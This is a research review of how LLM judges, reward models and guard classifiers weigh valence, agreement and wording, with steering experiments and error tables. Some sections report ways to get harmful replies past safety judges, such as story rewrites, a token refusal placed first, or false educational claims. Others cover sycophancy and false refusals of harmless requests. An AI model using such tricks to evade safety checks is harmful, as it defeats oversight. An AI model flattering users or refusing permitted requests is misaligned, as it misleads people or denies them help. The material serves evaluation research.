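Berg and Kaiser also traced the effect through the training of OLMo-2-32B. It was small in the pretrained model, increased after supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses), and grew to nearly its final size during DPO. The valence direction was nearly the same at every stage, so training seems to have changed only how the model used it. Berg and Kaiser suggest that during DPO a model may learn that positive representations tend to accompany preferred outputs. A reward model could learn the same association from preference pairs.

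However, the effect of visible wording also grew over these stages. The pretrained model barely favoured zones with more pleasant descriptions either, so later training may simply have taught it to answer questions about which option to choose. Steering a reward model at several points in its training would avoid this problem, because a reward model outputs a score without having to follow an instruction.

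## Do judgments of what is true share an axis with judgments of what is good?

Language models use a shared direction when they judge facts and opinions, but it probably represents the verdict they are about to give rather than how good or pleasant something is. A tendency to agree also explains LLM judges' acceptance of wrong answers better than valence does, although judges often miss the errors. The evidence on internal directions comes from models that were rating opinions, checking facts or answering questions. Those tasks resemble grading, but no experiment altered the direction while a judge graded another model's work.

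### One axis for opinions, words and facts

Lu and colleagues call the shared direction the valence–assent axis, where assent means accepting a claim. They began with 175 opinion statements on 40 topics. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, answered "A" to support a statement or "B" to oppose it, and in a second version rated its support from 0 to 9. The researchers recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, and ran principal component analysis at each of the model's 48 layers, using a balanced set of 134 statements.

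In later layers, the first component matched the model's answers more closely. The components from the two answer formats were most similar at layer 28 (r = 0.761), so the researchers used the first component from the A/B version at that layer as their axis. It explained 26.3% of the variation in the hidden states, and a statement's position along it correlated with the model's support for the statement (r = 0.892). No other component had a correlation with support above 0.3 in either direction.

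They then built two more axes in the same way. For the word axis, the model labelled single words, such as "gain" and "loss", as positive or negative. For the truth axis, it labelled simple claims about alphabetical order, such as "a" coming before "b", as right or wrong. The words' positions on the word axis correlated 0.964 with their positions on the opinion axis. The alphabet claims' positions on the truth axis correlated 0.995 with their positions on the opinion axis. The opinion axis was built from political and moral opinions, but it also sorted arithmetic. In a test with 1,000 sums, half of them wrong, the correlation was 0.988.

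### Steering the answer and the reasons

Lu and colleagues next steered the model along the opinion axis, which changed both its opinions and whether it labelled news headlines as positive or negative. In another test, the model chose between two words with no question to answer. Steering changed its choices between pairs such as "correct" and "incorrect" (a slope of 0.795) but had no detectable effect on neutral pairs such as "banana" and "apple" (0.03).

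In some tasks, the model wrote out its reasons before answering. One used 30 pairs of words to put in alphabetical order, and another used 30 yes-or-no questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Steering towards the false answer made the model give it more often, and the model frequently wrote false reasons to match. Asked whether toads are frogs, it wrote about their differences when steered towards "no" and about the biological group they share when steered towards "yes".

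Strong steering towards acceptance led two models to accept the false claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, but in different ways. Without steering, Qwen2.5-32B correctly wrote that "i" comes after "h" and rejected the claim. Under strong steering, it wrote that "i" comes before "h" and accepted the claim. Lu and colleagues call this kind of coherent reasoning from a false premise a coherent hallucination. At the two strongest settings, the 14-billion-parameter model still correctly wrote that "h" is the earlier letter, but answered "right".

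Both failures were common. In the alphabet task, relative to sound reasoning, each unit of steering towards the false answer multiplied the odds of a coherent hallucination by about 11 and the odds of correct reasons with a contradictory answer by about 8. A signal that shaped all of the model's reasoning about the question would mainly produce coherent hallucinations, whereas correct reasons with a contradictory answer look more like a direct effect on the final answer.

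The researchers also asked the model to evaluate 30 debatable statements in its own words. Steering changed both its arguments and its conclusions. At full strength, 66.7% of its arguments were still sound when steering pushed it towards opposition, but only 36.7% when steering pushed it towards support. This is unsurprising because the statements included the flat-earth theory and several other claims that are hard to defend honestly.

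Eight models from four families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, had a similar axis. In all of them, steering changed opinions and headline labels and produced more coherent hallucinations on the factual questions. The alphabet result comes from only four models, all versions of Qwen2.5, because the others were not accurate enough without steering to be worth testing.

### Valence or the coming verdict?

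Every task that Lu and colleagues used to build an axis ended in a positive or negative verdict, and they took the hidden states from the token just before the verdict. The axis might therefore represent which verdict the model is about to give and have nothing to do with valence.

The controls rule out some simpler explanations. The model answered "A" or "B" about opinions and "M" or "N" about headlines, so the axis can't just be a direction for a word like "support". The letter for the positive answer always came first, which could have created a preference for the first option. But steering also moved the 0-to-9 ratings, where the lowest number came first. The neutral word pairs show that steering doesn't favour one word over another at random.

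None of these controls separates valence from a positive verdict, because an "A" that means "I support this" is still a positive verdict. The word-pair test comes closest, since the model wasn't judging anything. But many of the 80 pairs are verdicts, such as "valid" and "invalid" or "support" and "oppose", and the reported slope pools them with pairs that aren't, such as "happy" and "sad". If steering moved "happy" and "sad" as strongly as "valid" and "invalid", that would be better evidence for valence.

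*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this kind of problem perfect aliasing. If two labels agree on every example used to fit a direction, the examples can't show which label the direction measures. In the tasks above, accepting a claim always went with a positive answer. Asking "Is this wrong?" about half of the claims would separate the two, because the right response to a true claim would then be "no".

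The high correlations also overstate how alike the axes are. As with the persona probes of Gilg and colleagues, different directions can sort examples in much the same way. When Lu and colleagues compared the axes directly in Qwen2.5-14B, the opinion axis had a similarity of only 0.556 with the word axis and 0.640 with the truth axis. A short calculation shows how a similarity of 0.640 can produce a correlation of 0.995. Let c be the cosine between the opinion axis and the truth axis, λ the variance of the hidden states along the truth axis, and s² their variance along the part of the opinion axis at right angles to it. Because the truth axis is a principal component of these hidden states, positions along the two parts are uncorrelated, and the correlation between positions on the two axes is

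c√λ / √(c²λ + (1 − c²)s²)

With c = 0.64, this reaches 0.995 when λ is about 140 times s². A ratio that large is plausible for the alphabet claims, which differ mainly in their letters and in whether the model treats them as correct.

Lu and colleagues also checked whether the axis followed the facts about alphabetical order or the model's answers. The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen "right" example lies further along the axis than a randomly chosen "wrong" one. An AUC of 0.5 is what random guessing would give, and 1 is perfect.

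| Model | AUC for its own answers | AUC for the facts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.999 | 0.719 | 69% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.000 | 0.887 | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.986 | 0.916 | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.969 | 0.748 | 69% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.000 | 0.706 | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.000 | 0.990 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.978 | 0.961 | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.938 | 0.999 | 78% |

Gemma's answers were about as accurate as chance, yet the axis predicted them perfectly. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly reflects a model's internal confidence rather than external correctness. Qwen2.5-72B is an exception, because its axis matched the facts more closely than its answers did. In that model, the axis can't just encode the answer the model is about to give.

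### Directions that follow the model's own answer

Directions that researchers have labelled "correctness" or "safety" may instead follow how probable the model finds each answer. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue this in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, which tested four models that were answering multiple-choice questions, not grading.

One probe was trained on pairs of right and wrong answers where the model gave the right answer more probability, and another on pairs where it gave the wrong answer more. Both probes learned to score right answers higher. On new questions, the first probe chose the right answer more often than a baseline that picks the answer with the highest average log-probability, while the second did worse than the baseline. This happened in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

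A third kind of probe was trained only on wrong answers, to rank them by how much the model favoured them. In Qwen2.5-7B, it still picked the right answer to 78% of new science questions, compared with 50% for the baseline. Models usually favour right answers, so a direction that tracks the model's preferred answer can be mistaken for a truth detector until the model is confidently wrong. A judge that relied on such a direction would give high scores to answers that matched its own, whatever their tone.

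Steering suggests that the valence–assent axis isn't quite the same as a vector built to favour correct answers. In Gemma-3-4B, that vector gave the larger boost to whichever answer the model already preferred, even if it was wrong. The valence–assent axis instead pushed models towards accepting a claim, including claims they had first rejected. "Assent" therefore describes the axis better than "confidence".

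### Truth directions and negation

Other research looks for truth directions in models that are simply reading statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France." Marks and Tegmark showed in 2024 that such directions work across topics and sentence structures, according to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026). But Levinstein and Herrmann found that some earlier truth classifiers failed on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia."

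Negation is a useful test because it separates truth from association. A model that only registers that Paris goes with France will succeed on the first sentence and fail on the second. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) writes each fact in four forms and computes two directions:

t_A = mean(affirmative true) − mean(affirmative false)

t_N = mean(negated true) − mean(negated false)

If the model represents truth regardless of wording, t_A and t_N point the same way, and their sum is a general truth direction. If it represents only association, they point in opposite directions and their sum is close to zero. Their difference, t_A − t_N, captures whatever depends on polarity (whether the sentence is affirmative or negated).

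Poulis and colleagues found both patterns in Llama-3.1-8B, at different depths. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on affirmative statements got negated ones almost perfectly backwards. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% of truth-related variation and the general direction about 10%. The two explained equal shares at layer 12, and by the middle layers the general direction was dominant. Bürger and colleagues had proposed in 2024 that models need both directions to represent truth, but they studied only layer 12, which Poulis and colleagues consider a transition point.

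A general truth direction that also works on negated statements is hard to explain as a response to positive wording, since "not" appears in both true and false sentences. It also differs from the direction a model uses when asked for a verdict. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the truth direction became nearly orthogonal to the one for bare statements, and probes trained on bare statements failed at some layers. Directions from differently worded questions were closely aligned with each other.

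Lu and colleagues always asked for a verdict, so the overlap they found between truth and value may arise only when a model has to accept or reject something. An LLM judge always has to do this, but a reward model is not asked for a verdict and so may represent truth differently.

A single axis also leaves out some of what models represent about truth. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, found that the directions for "true" and "false" are not opposites. Their better probe needed an effective 1.93 dimensions for the two, rather than 1. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* reports an AUC of 0.938 for one axis in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 0.989 for a probe that could use the whole hidden state.

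### How often judges accept wrong answers

If judges lean towards positive verdicts, they should accept wrong answers more often than they reject right ones. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 14 models could check feedback on 366 faulty Python programs from high-school students. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Overall accuracy hides this because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge with rates of 96% and 25% would be right about 91% of the time, while one that accepted everything would be right about 92.5% of the time.

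Such a judge may be too willing to accept, or it may be unable to tell good feedback from bad. Signal detection theory, a standard model in psychology, separates the two. It assumes that a judge forms an estimate of each answer's quality and accepts any answer above a threshold, and that the estimates for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½(z(H) + z(F))

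where H is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, F is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A larger d′ means the judge distinguishes right from wrong better. A negative c means it is lenient, and a positive c means it is strict.

| Evaluator | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
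| Judge with rates of 96% and 25%, code feedback | 96% | 75% | 1.08 | −1.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, code feedback | 83.8% | 46.5% | 1.07 | −0.45 |
| LLM verifier, mathematics | 83.8% | 33.6% | 1.41 | −0.28 |
| AceMath-7B reward model | 60.8% | 2.0% | 2.33 | +0.89 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught more invalid feedback than any other judge in the study by Jain and colleagues, but it also rejected the most valid feedback. Its d′ is almost the same as in the row above, so it seems to have been stricter but no better at telling valid feedback from invalid. The other judges' leniency was therefore partly due to where they set their threshold, which is consistent with a bias towards acceptance.

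The error rates for the other two evaluators come from *Checking the Checkers* by Gupta and Joshi (2026), who conclude that model-based verifiers generally lean towards accepting answers. The AceMath reward model was an exception and rejected 39.2% of correct answers. Its d′ isn't comparable with the others, because the wrong answers it judged were artificially corrupted and may have been easy to spot. A reward model also has no natural point of acceptance, so its strictness partly depends on the score someone chooses as a pass.

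How often a judge accepts wrong answers depends on how convincing the errors are, as well as on its threshold. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check each other's solutions. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. A fixed tendency to accept would not produce this difference. If the judge's threshold stayed the same, the stronger model's errors looked better to it by 1.4 standard deviations. The paper found that weak models make obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models carry an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument. As models improve, judges may accept more wrong answers even if their thresholds don't change.

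### Agreement, approval or valence?

A preference for pleasant content is a poor explanation of the results on code feedback. The feedback pointed out faults in students' programs, so its content was mostly negative, and a judge with that preference should have tended to reject it. The judge's leniency could still come from a preference for giving positive verdicts, or from a tendency to agree with whatever claim it is given. These usually have the same effect, but they differ when the claim is that something is bad.

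*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested this with judges that examine records of an AI agent's work, adding notes to their input that asserted the work had succeeded or failed. On four of five datasets, notes asserting failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes asserting success. Judges that preferred positive verdicts would have shown the opposite pattern. These judges were agreeing with claims, including negative ones. A note had a much larger effect when it stated that a problem existed than when it asked the judge to check for one, and a note that named a source but asserted nothing had no more effect than a placebo of the same length.

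Asking about each item in both a positive and a negative form also separates a judge's tendency to agree from its approval of the item. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (2026) did this with 14 judges on four tasks. The wording changed the judges' answers, but some model families leaned towards agreement and others towards rejection, which is evidence against a bias towards agreement shared by all judges.

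Asking a model both questions gives a simple measure of this bias. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) asks whether an action was wrong and whether it was acceptable, and calculates

β = P("yes" to "wrong") + P("yes" to "acceptable") − 1

A consistent model says "yes" to exactly one of the two, so β is 0. A positive β means the model says "yes" too often, regardless of what "yes" implies about the action. User pressure shifted β towards "no" in 37 of 90 combinations of model and pressure type, and towards "yes" in 9. The models were making moral judgments, not grading.

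*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reports a similar preference for "no", but one of the comparisons behind that finding is mistaken. Five models classified legal texts by answering questions that asked them to agree or to disagree with a label, and Braun concluded that in English they favoured "no" whichever of the two it meant. In the "disagree" question, "no" corresponds to the first label, but Braun compared the number of "no" answers with how often the models had chosen the second label in a neutral version of the question. Putting Braun's English counts into the formula for β, with "agree" and "disagree" in place of "acceptable" and "wrong", gives an excess of "yes" answers of 20 to 30 percentage points in four of the models and about −2 points in GPT-4o. Those four models tended to say "yes" to both questions, as a bias towards assent predicts, though the awkward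 "disagree" wording may also have confused them.

The task and the instructions can also change a judge's leniency. In *UDHRBench* (2026), three of four judges missed human rights violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers, while ChatGPT did the reverse. Fanar, one of the three, missed about 14 violations for every acceptable answer it wrongly flagged, but adding examples to one version of the prompt brought this closer to five. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often rejected correct code when they had to explain and fix it as they judged it. A tendency to follow what the prompt asserts or implies explains more of these changes than a fixed preference for positive verdicts does, since a request to fix code suggests that the code is broken.

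## Do safety judgments track harm or unpleasant content?

Safety evaluators respond to harm more than to unpleasantness, but alarming words, sensitive topics and signs of refusal also affect their verdicts. When researchers changed only the tone of a text, few verdicts changed. This evidence comes from models grading or classifying text. The main experiments on valence and arousal used models answering requests, so they are only indirect evidence about judges.

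### Two cases that separate the explanations

Harmful text is usually unpleasant, so an evaluator that detected only unpleasantness would do well on most safety tests. But it would flag harmless text on a grim subject, such as a nurse's question about the signs of an overdose. It would also pass harmful text in friendly words, such as a cheerful message urging someone to stop taking essential medicine.

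To test whether an evaluator relies on valence, researchers can compare its judgments of texts that are equally harmful but differ in how pleasant they are. A high rate of flagging harmless text or missing harmful text isn't enough evidence on its own, because it may only reflect a low or high threshold for flagging.

Much of the evidence concerns guard models, language models trained to label requests or replies as safe or unsafe. They are in effect LLM judges with one narrow task.

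### False alarms on harmless text

XSTest, a standard test of the first case, includes harmless requests that contain alarming words. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) gives the example of asking how to kill (stop) a running Python process. The best classifier in that paper had an F1 score of 92.9 out of 100 on XSTest. Both false alarms and misses lower F1, so the score doesn't show which error was more common.

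*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) reports the two errors separately. Six general-purpose models decided whether to flag items from seven tests, with about 200 items per test, roughly half of them harmless. The table compares XSTest with ToxiChat, a set of online conversations, and ToxiGen, whose statements about groups of people often express hostility without slurs.

| Model | False alarms, XSTest | False alarms, ToxiChat | Misses, XSTest | Misses, ToxiGen |
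|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 28% | 6% | 0% | 5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 34% | 7% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21% | 4% | 0% | 28% |
| Mistral-7B | 36% | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9% | 2% | 16% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 86% | 0% | 1% |

Every model raised more false alarms on XSTest than on ToxiChat, as we would expect if alarming words influenced them. But Mistral and OLMo did worse on another test, Aegis, than on XSTest, flagging 65% and 41% of its harmless items. Llama flagged most harmless items in every test, so its 97% mainly reflects a low threshold for flagging.

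Even that threshold depended on the format of the question. When Hu replaced the letters with "flag" and "do not flag", Llama's false alarm rate on XSTest fell from 97% to 33% and Gemma's from 34% to 14%, although the requests were equally alarming in both formats.

Some false alarms have little to do with unpleasantness. Llama and Mistral both flagged a person's account of coming out to their parents, which the person described as hard but freeing. This resembles the low scores that reward models gave to words for minority groups. *GLiGuard* (2026), which describes a safety classifier, reports false alarms on figurative uses of "punish" and "burn it down", and on questions about family gatherings and romantic interest. A valence signal could explain the false alarms on figurative language but not those on family gatherings, which suggest that the classifier responds to topics that often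 appear in harmful requests.

Guard models raise fewer false alarms. Averaged over six of the tests, Llama Guard 3 flagged 5% of harmless items and ShieldGemma 4%, compared with 33% for the general-purpose models. But Llama Guard 3 missed 35% of harmful items and ShieldGemma 50%, compared with 18% for the general-purpose models. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of its misses are harms it wasn't trained to detect. WildGuard had a better balance, with 13% false alarms and 11% misses.

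Developers can train a classifier not to rely on alarming words. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model trained on pairs of requests that share a topic and vocabulary but differ in intent, so the model can't tell them apart by subject or by how grim the words are. The smaller version averaged a false-alarm rate of 4.3% and a miss rate of 9.5% across seven tests. Those tests did not include XSTest, so the averages don't isolate the effect on alarming but harmless requests.

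### Misses on harmful text in milder words

ToxiGen only partly tests the second case. One of its statements, that disabled children should be kept out of public schools, contains no slur but has an unpleasant meaning, so an evaluator that represents content valence well could still flag it. Gemma and Mistral flagged it, but OLMo did not.

Rewriting harmful replies in another style is a closer test. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) used a language model to turn replies into lists, news reports and stories. Human annotators gave the new versions almost exactly the same labels as the originals. Lists barely affected the judges. Stories raised the miss rate of HarmBench's judge from 12% to 36%, ShieldGemma's from 50% to 70% and WildGuard's from 2% to 12%, but Llama Guard 3's fell from 4% to 2%.

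A story isn't necessarily more pleasant than a list of facts, and the narrative form may have made the replies look like fiction rather than advice. Those three judges also raised fewer false alarms on stories, so part of the change was a general shift towards judging replies safe. The test had only 50 harmful replies, so the largest increase amounts to 12 more misses.

In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested seven LLM-based judges and a simple keyword filter on 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals. They added fixed text before or after the original replies, which they left unchanged. Some additions changed only the tone, for example by expressing ethical concern. Others made a new claim, such as a false statement of educational purpose.

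Tone-only additions changed an average of 2.1% of correct verdicts from GPT-4o-mini and 1.7% from Llama Guard 4. For the other LLM-based judges, the average was 0.6% or less. Added claims changed about three times as many verdicts as tone did in GPT-4o-mini and Llama Guard 4. The most effective claim, a token refusal placed before the harmful content, changed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts but only 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. A shorter prompt telling GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone and framing reduced its rate from 19.9% to 1.7%.

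The same study also added remarks about weapons and violence to harmless refusals, which changed at most 2.3% of any LLM-based judge's correct verdicts. These judges therefore resisted both errors that reliance on valence would predict. However, the additions were short, and those meant to make harmful replies look safe were solemn rather than cheerful. When one closing remark called the content dangerous, Llama Guard 4 caught 16 harmful replies it had previously missed.

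In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested whether a friendly addition affects safety judgments. Eleven LLM judges compared each reply with a copy that ended by offering more help, and said which was safer. The right answer was always a tie. The net preference for the friendly copy ranged from −17 to +10 percentage points and was within 5 points of zero for eight judges. When the copy instead began with an apology for being unable to respond, nine judges preferred it by 39 to 97 points, although the rest of the reply was the same.

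An apology is less cheerful than an offer of help, so a preference for pleasant text can't explain the difference. The judges seem to have learned that safe replies often begin with an apology. In a test closer to normal use, where the judges compared replies from two different models, adding an apology shifted a model's win rate by at most 15 points, and adding a friendly ending shifted it by at most 2.

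### Safety features in a reward model

The tests above show which texts mislead evaluators, but not what the evaluators represent. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for safety-related features inside two small reward models, built from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. They trained the models on about 102,000 preference pairs about safety.

Their tool was a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set. For a hidden state x, it computes

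z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

where z lists how active each feature is, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. TopK keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂. In *SAFER*, the set contained 16,384 features, and at most 64 could be active at once. The hope is that each feature will correspond to one recognisable idea, which rarely happens with single numbers in a hidden state.

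The researchers added up each feature's activity at the ends of sentences, over all preferred responses (h⁺) and all rejected ones (h⁻). They then gave feature i the score

s_i = (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻) / (h_i⁺ + h_i⁻ + C)

where C is the average total activity of a feature, which keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated the highest-ranked features for relevance to safety from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept 32 features rated 5.

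To test whether these features mattered, the researchers scored each preference pair in the training data by how much more the preferred response activated the "safe" features than the rejected response did, and how much less it activated the "unsafe" ones. They then reversed the labels of the highest-scoring pairs and retrained the reward models. The table shows the smaller model's accuracy on RewardBench after retraining with 5% of the labels reversed.

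| Pairs with reversed labels | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| Chosen at random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| Chosen by difference in reward | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| Chosen by *SAFER* | 71.8 | 91.3 |

The features evidently identified pairs that taught the model about safety specifically. Removing the lowest-scoring 4% of pairs instead raised safety accuracy from 92.3 to 94.2 in the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 in the larger one. Removing a random 4% gave 93.0 and 94.3, so the improvement was small.

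The features mix harm, refusal and tone. One responds to declining illegal requests, another to cybercrime and a third to insults. The selection method couldn't have separated these, because GPT-4o's instructions gave "unsafe content or refusal" as examples of the top rating. The top-ranked feature supposedly captured content that promotes harm, yet its positive score means it was more active in preferred responses. It may instead represent a harmful topic, which safe replies often mention while declining to help.

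The pair scores can also rank a refusal as safer than a harmless answer. In one pair, a user asks how to "poison the atmosphere" in a story. The preferred response gives writing advice and the rejected one refuses, but the pair's score is −1.39, which ranks the refusal as safer. Removing low-scoring pairs could therefore delete examples that teach a reward model to accept harmless requests. Shi and colleagues report only overall safety accuracy, which could hide an increase in unnecessary refusals.

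They also multiplied the activity of one feature by five while the reward model was scoring. The feature responded to refusing harmful requests, promoting peace and discouraging violence. The change raised the scores of preferred responses by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 in 20 ordinary chat pairs. A feature for general pleasantness should have been active in ordinary chat too. But the test was very small and did not include other features for comparison.

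### Steering refusal and sycophancy

Sun and colleagues tested whether their valence and arousal axes affected safety behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B. The model was answering requests, not judging them. They measured refusal on the harmless requests in XSTest and OKTest and the harmful ones in HarmBench. They measured sycophancy with multiple-choice questions in which the user first states an opinion, counting how often the model chose the matching answer. A dash means the paper's text and tables don't give a comparable figure.

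| Test | Unsteered | Lower arousal | Higher arousal | Negative valence | Positive valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, refusals | 8% | 86% | – | 55% | 2% |
| OKTest, refusals | 20% | 86% | – | – | – |
| HarmBench, refusals | 87% | 94% | 5% | – | – |
| Political Typology, agreement | 78% | 61% | 84% | 47% | – |
| NLP Survey, agreement | 97% | 84% | – | 91% | 85% |
| PhilPapers, agreement | 69% | 65% | 71% | – | – |

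Lowering arousal made the model refuse more and agree less, and raising it did the opposite. Steering valence also had large effects, including the largest drop in agreement, but they were less consistent. On NLP Survey, steering valence in either direction reduced agreement. Steering along random directions had little effect on either refusal or agreement.

The arousal figures for refusal, which show the largest changes, are from a steering strength of 0.45, at which 29% to 71% of replies no longer resembled the model's normal output. At a strength of 0.10, which barely affected the model's mathematics, HarmBench refusals only rose from 86.5% to 90.0% or fell to 82.5%. Qwen3-14B produced almost no abnormal text, but even at a strength of 3.0 its refusal rate ranged only from 67.0% to 95.5%.

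Sun and colleagues attribute these effects to "lexical mediation", in which steering makes some opening words more probable than others and the rest of the reply follows from them. Steering has this effect because words typical of refusal lie towards negative valence and low arousal, while words typical of compliance, such as "Here", lie towards positive valence. Llama began 83.4% of its refusals with "I", usually as part of "I can't", but only 4.6% of its other replies. Raising arousal by 0.30 reduced the combined probability of the refusal words at the start of a HarmBench reply from 89.6% to 65.4%.

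To test this account, the researchers froze the raw scores of 21 typical words at their values from the start of the reply. Refusals fell from 86.5% to 26.0%, while freezing 21 random words changed nothing. Refusal therefore depends on those typical words, but the evidence that steering works only through them is weaker. Lowering arousal by 0.10 raised refusals by 3.5 points without freezing and by 18 points with the typical words frozen, though the frozen scores may already have included the effect of steering.

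The account also doesn't fully explain why arousal worked better. In the paper, the average positions of words for refusal and compliance differ about three times as much in valence as in arousal, but the reported angle between the two groups implies the reverse.

The same effect might occur in a judge that replies "safe" or "unsafe", since the two words differ in valence. Steering could then change the judge's verdicts without changing its representation of how harmful the text is. This explanation would not apply to a reward model, which outputs no words.

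### Harm, refusal and negative sentiment inside models

A common method for finding a refusal direction, described in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), takes the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. Models tend to refuse the harmful requests, so the direction can represent both harm and refusal.

Probes trained to detect harmful requests may also be detecting how the requests are phrased. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes were at least 98% accurate on new requests from the datasets they were trained on. The researchers then replaced the harmful content with something harmless but kept the grammar, for example by changing a question about making a bomb to one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these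 requests as harmful. After GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions, the probes flagged at most about 17%.

Bread is not an unpleasant subject, so valence can't explain those errors. The probes had learned how people phrase harmful requests in these datasets. They also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless requests in XSTest, so they had learned alarming words too. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes a detector that follows hidden states across layers. Its false alarm rate averaged less than 1.5% on seven sets of harmless prompts, but those were ordinary tasks such as mathematics and coding.

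There is better evidence that refusal is distinct from negative sentiment. Sun and colleagues found that Llama's refusal direction is at 86.5° to the plane containing valence and arousal, so only about 0.4% of the direction's squared length lies in that plane. Steering along the refusal direction at a strength of 0.30 cut the HarmBench refusal rate to 2.0%, while the rate was about 59% when they raised arousal by the same amount. The model can therefore refuse in a way that depends little on valence or arousal, although features in nearly perpendicular directions can still rise and fall together in real text.

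## Is reward-model sycophancy a preference for positive responses?

Reward-model sycophancy is only partly a preference for positive responses. Reward models often favour answers that agree with a user who is wrong, even when the competing answers have the same tone, which a preference for positive text can't explain. Such a preference could explain some flattery, since steering towards positive emotions makes models more sycophantic. The evidence on grading comes from reward models and LLM judges, but the experiments below that steered emotion, praise or agreement used models answering users.

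### When the user dislikes the text

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as endorsing a user's false belief when the prompt reveals that belief. Flattery is another form, and *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) notes that a model can praise a user without agreeing with them, and vice versa. An evaluator is sycophantic if it scores replies that flatter the user or endorse their false belief above better ones.

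Suppose a user shares a poem, and an evaluator compares a favourable review with a critical one. If the user likes the poem, sycophancy and a preference for positive text both favour the favourable review, so we can't tell which one caused the choice. If the user dislikes the poem, a sycophantic evaluator favours the critical review, while one that prefers positive text still favours praise.

The favourable review's lead in score is

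m + p + s if the user likes the poem

m + p − s if the user dislikes it

where m is the lead that praise deserves on merit, p is a bonus for positive text, and s is a bonus for matching the user's opinion. For a mediocre poem, where both reviews are equally fair, m is zero.

| Evaluator | Lead if the user likes the poem | Lead if the user dislikes it |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic (p = 0, s = 1) | +1 | −1 |
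| Driven by valence (p = 1, s = 0) | +1 | +1 |
| Mixed (p = 0.5, s = 0.5) | +1 | 0 |

Half the difference between the two leads is s, and their average is m + p. Researchers need texts of known quality to separate p from m, because an evaluator should favour praise when a poem is good.

A positive s might also simply mean that the evaluator prefers replies that match the tone of the user's message. "I really dislike this poem" expresses an opinion, but it is also negative in tone. Testing messages from a user who likes the poem but is upset about something else would distinguish tone matching from agreement with the user's opinion.

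### Siding with the user on facts

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that five leading AI assistants were sycophantic across a range of writing tasks. According to *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026), they also found that human preference data tended to favour answers that matched the user's views over accurate ones. Reward models sometimes showed the same preference.

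*Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* proposes a cause of sycophancy that resembles the valence hypothesis. People may rate an answer poorly because it is wrong or because it is socially uncomfortable, and a reward model may learn to treat the two reasons as the same. If so, it would give low scores to unwelcome answers, including correct ones.

Newer results suggest that discomfort isn't necessary for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues tested reward models for agreement with the user. The competing answers were mostly short options in mathematics and general knowledge, so they hardly differed in tone. The table shows how often each model favoured the user's suggestion when it was wrong and when it was right.

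| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3-based, 8 billion parameters | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork, Llama-based, 8 billion | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-based, 0.6 billion | 43% | 84% |
| Allen AI, Llama-based, 8 billion | 58% | nearly 100% |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa-based | 63% | 60% |

A bonus for agreement alone would have kept the right-hand column at 100%, because the models had already answered these questions correctly. Three models scored 89% or lower, so the extra sentence also disrupted their judgment in some other way. But in the four newer models, these errors were much less common than agreement with a wrong suggestion.

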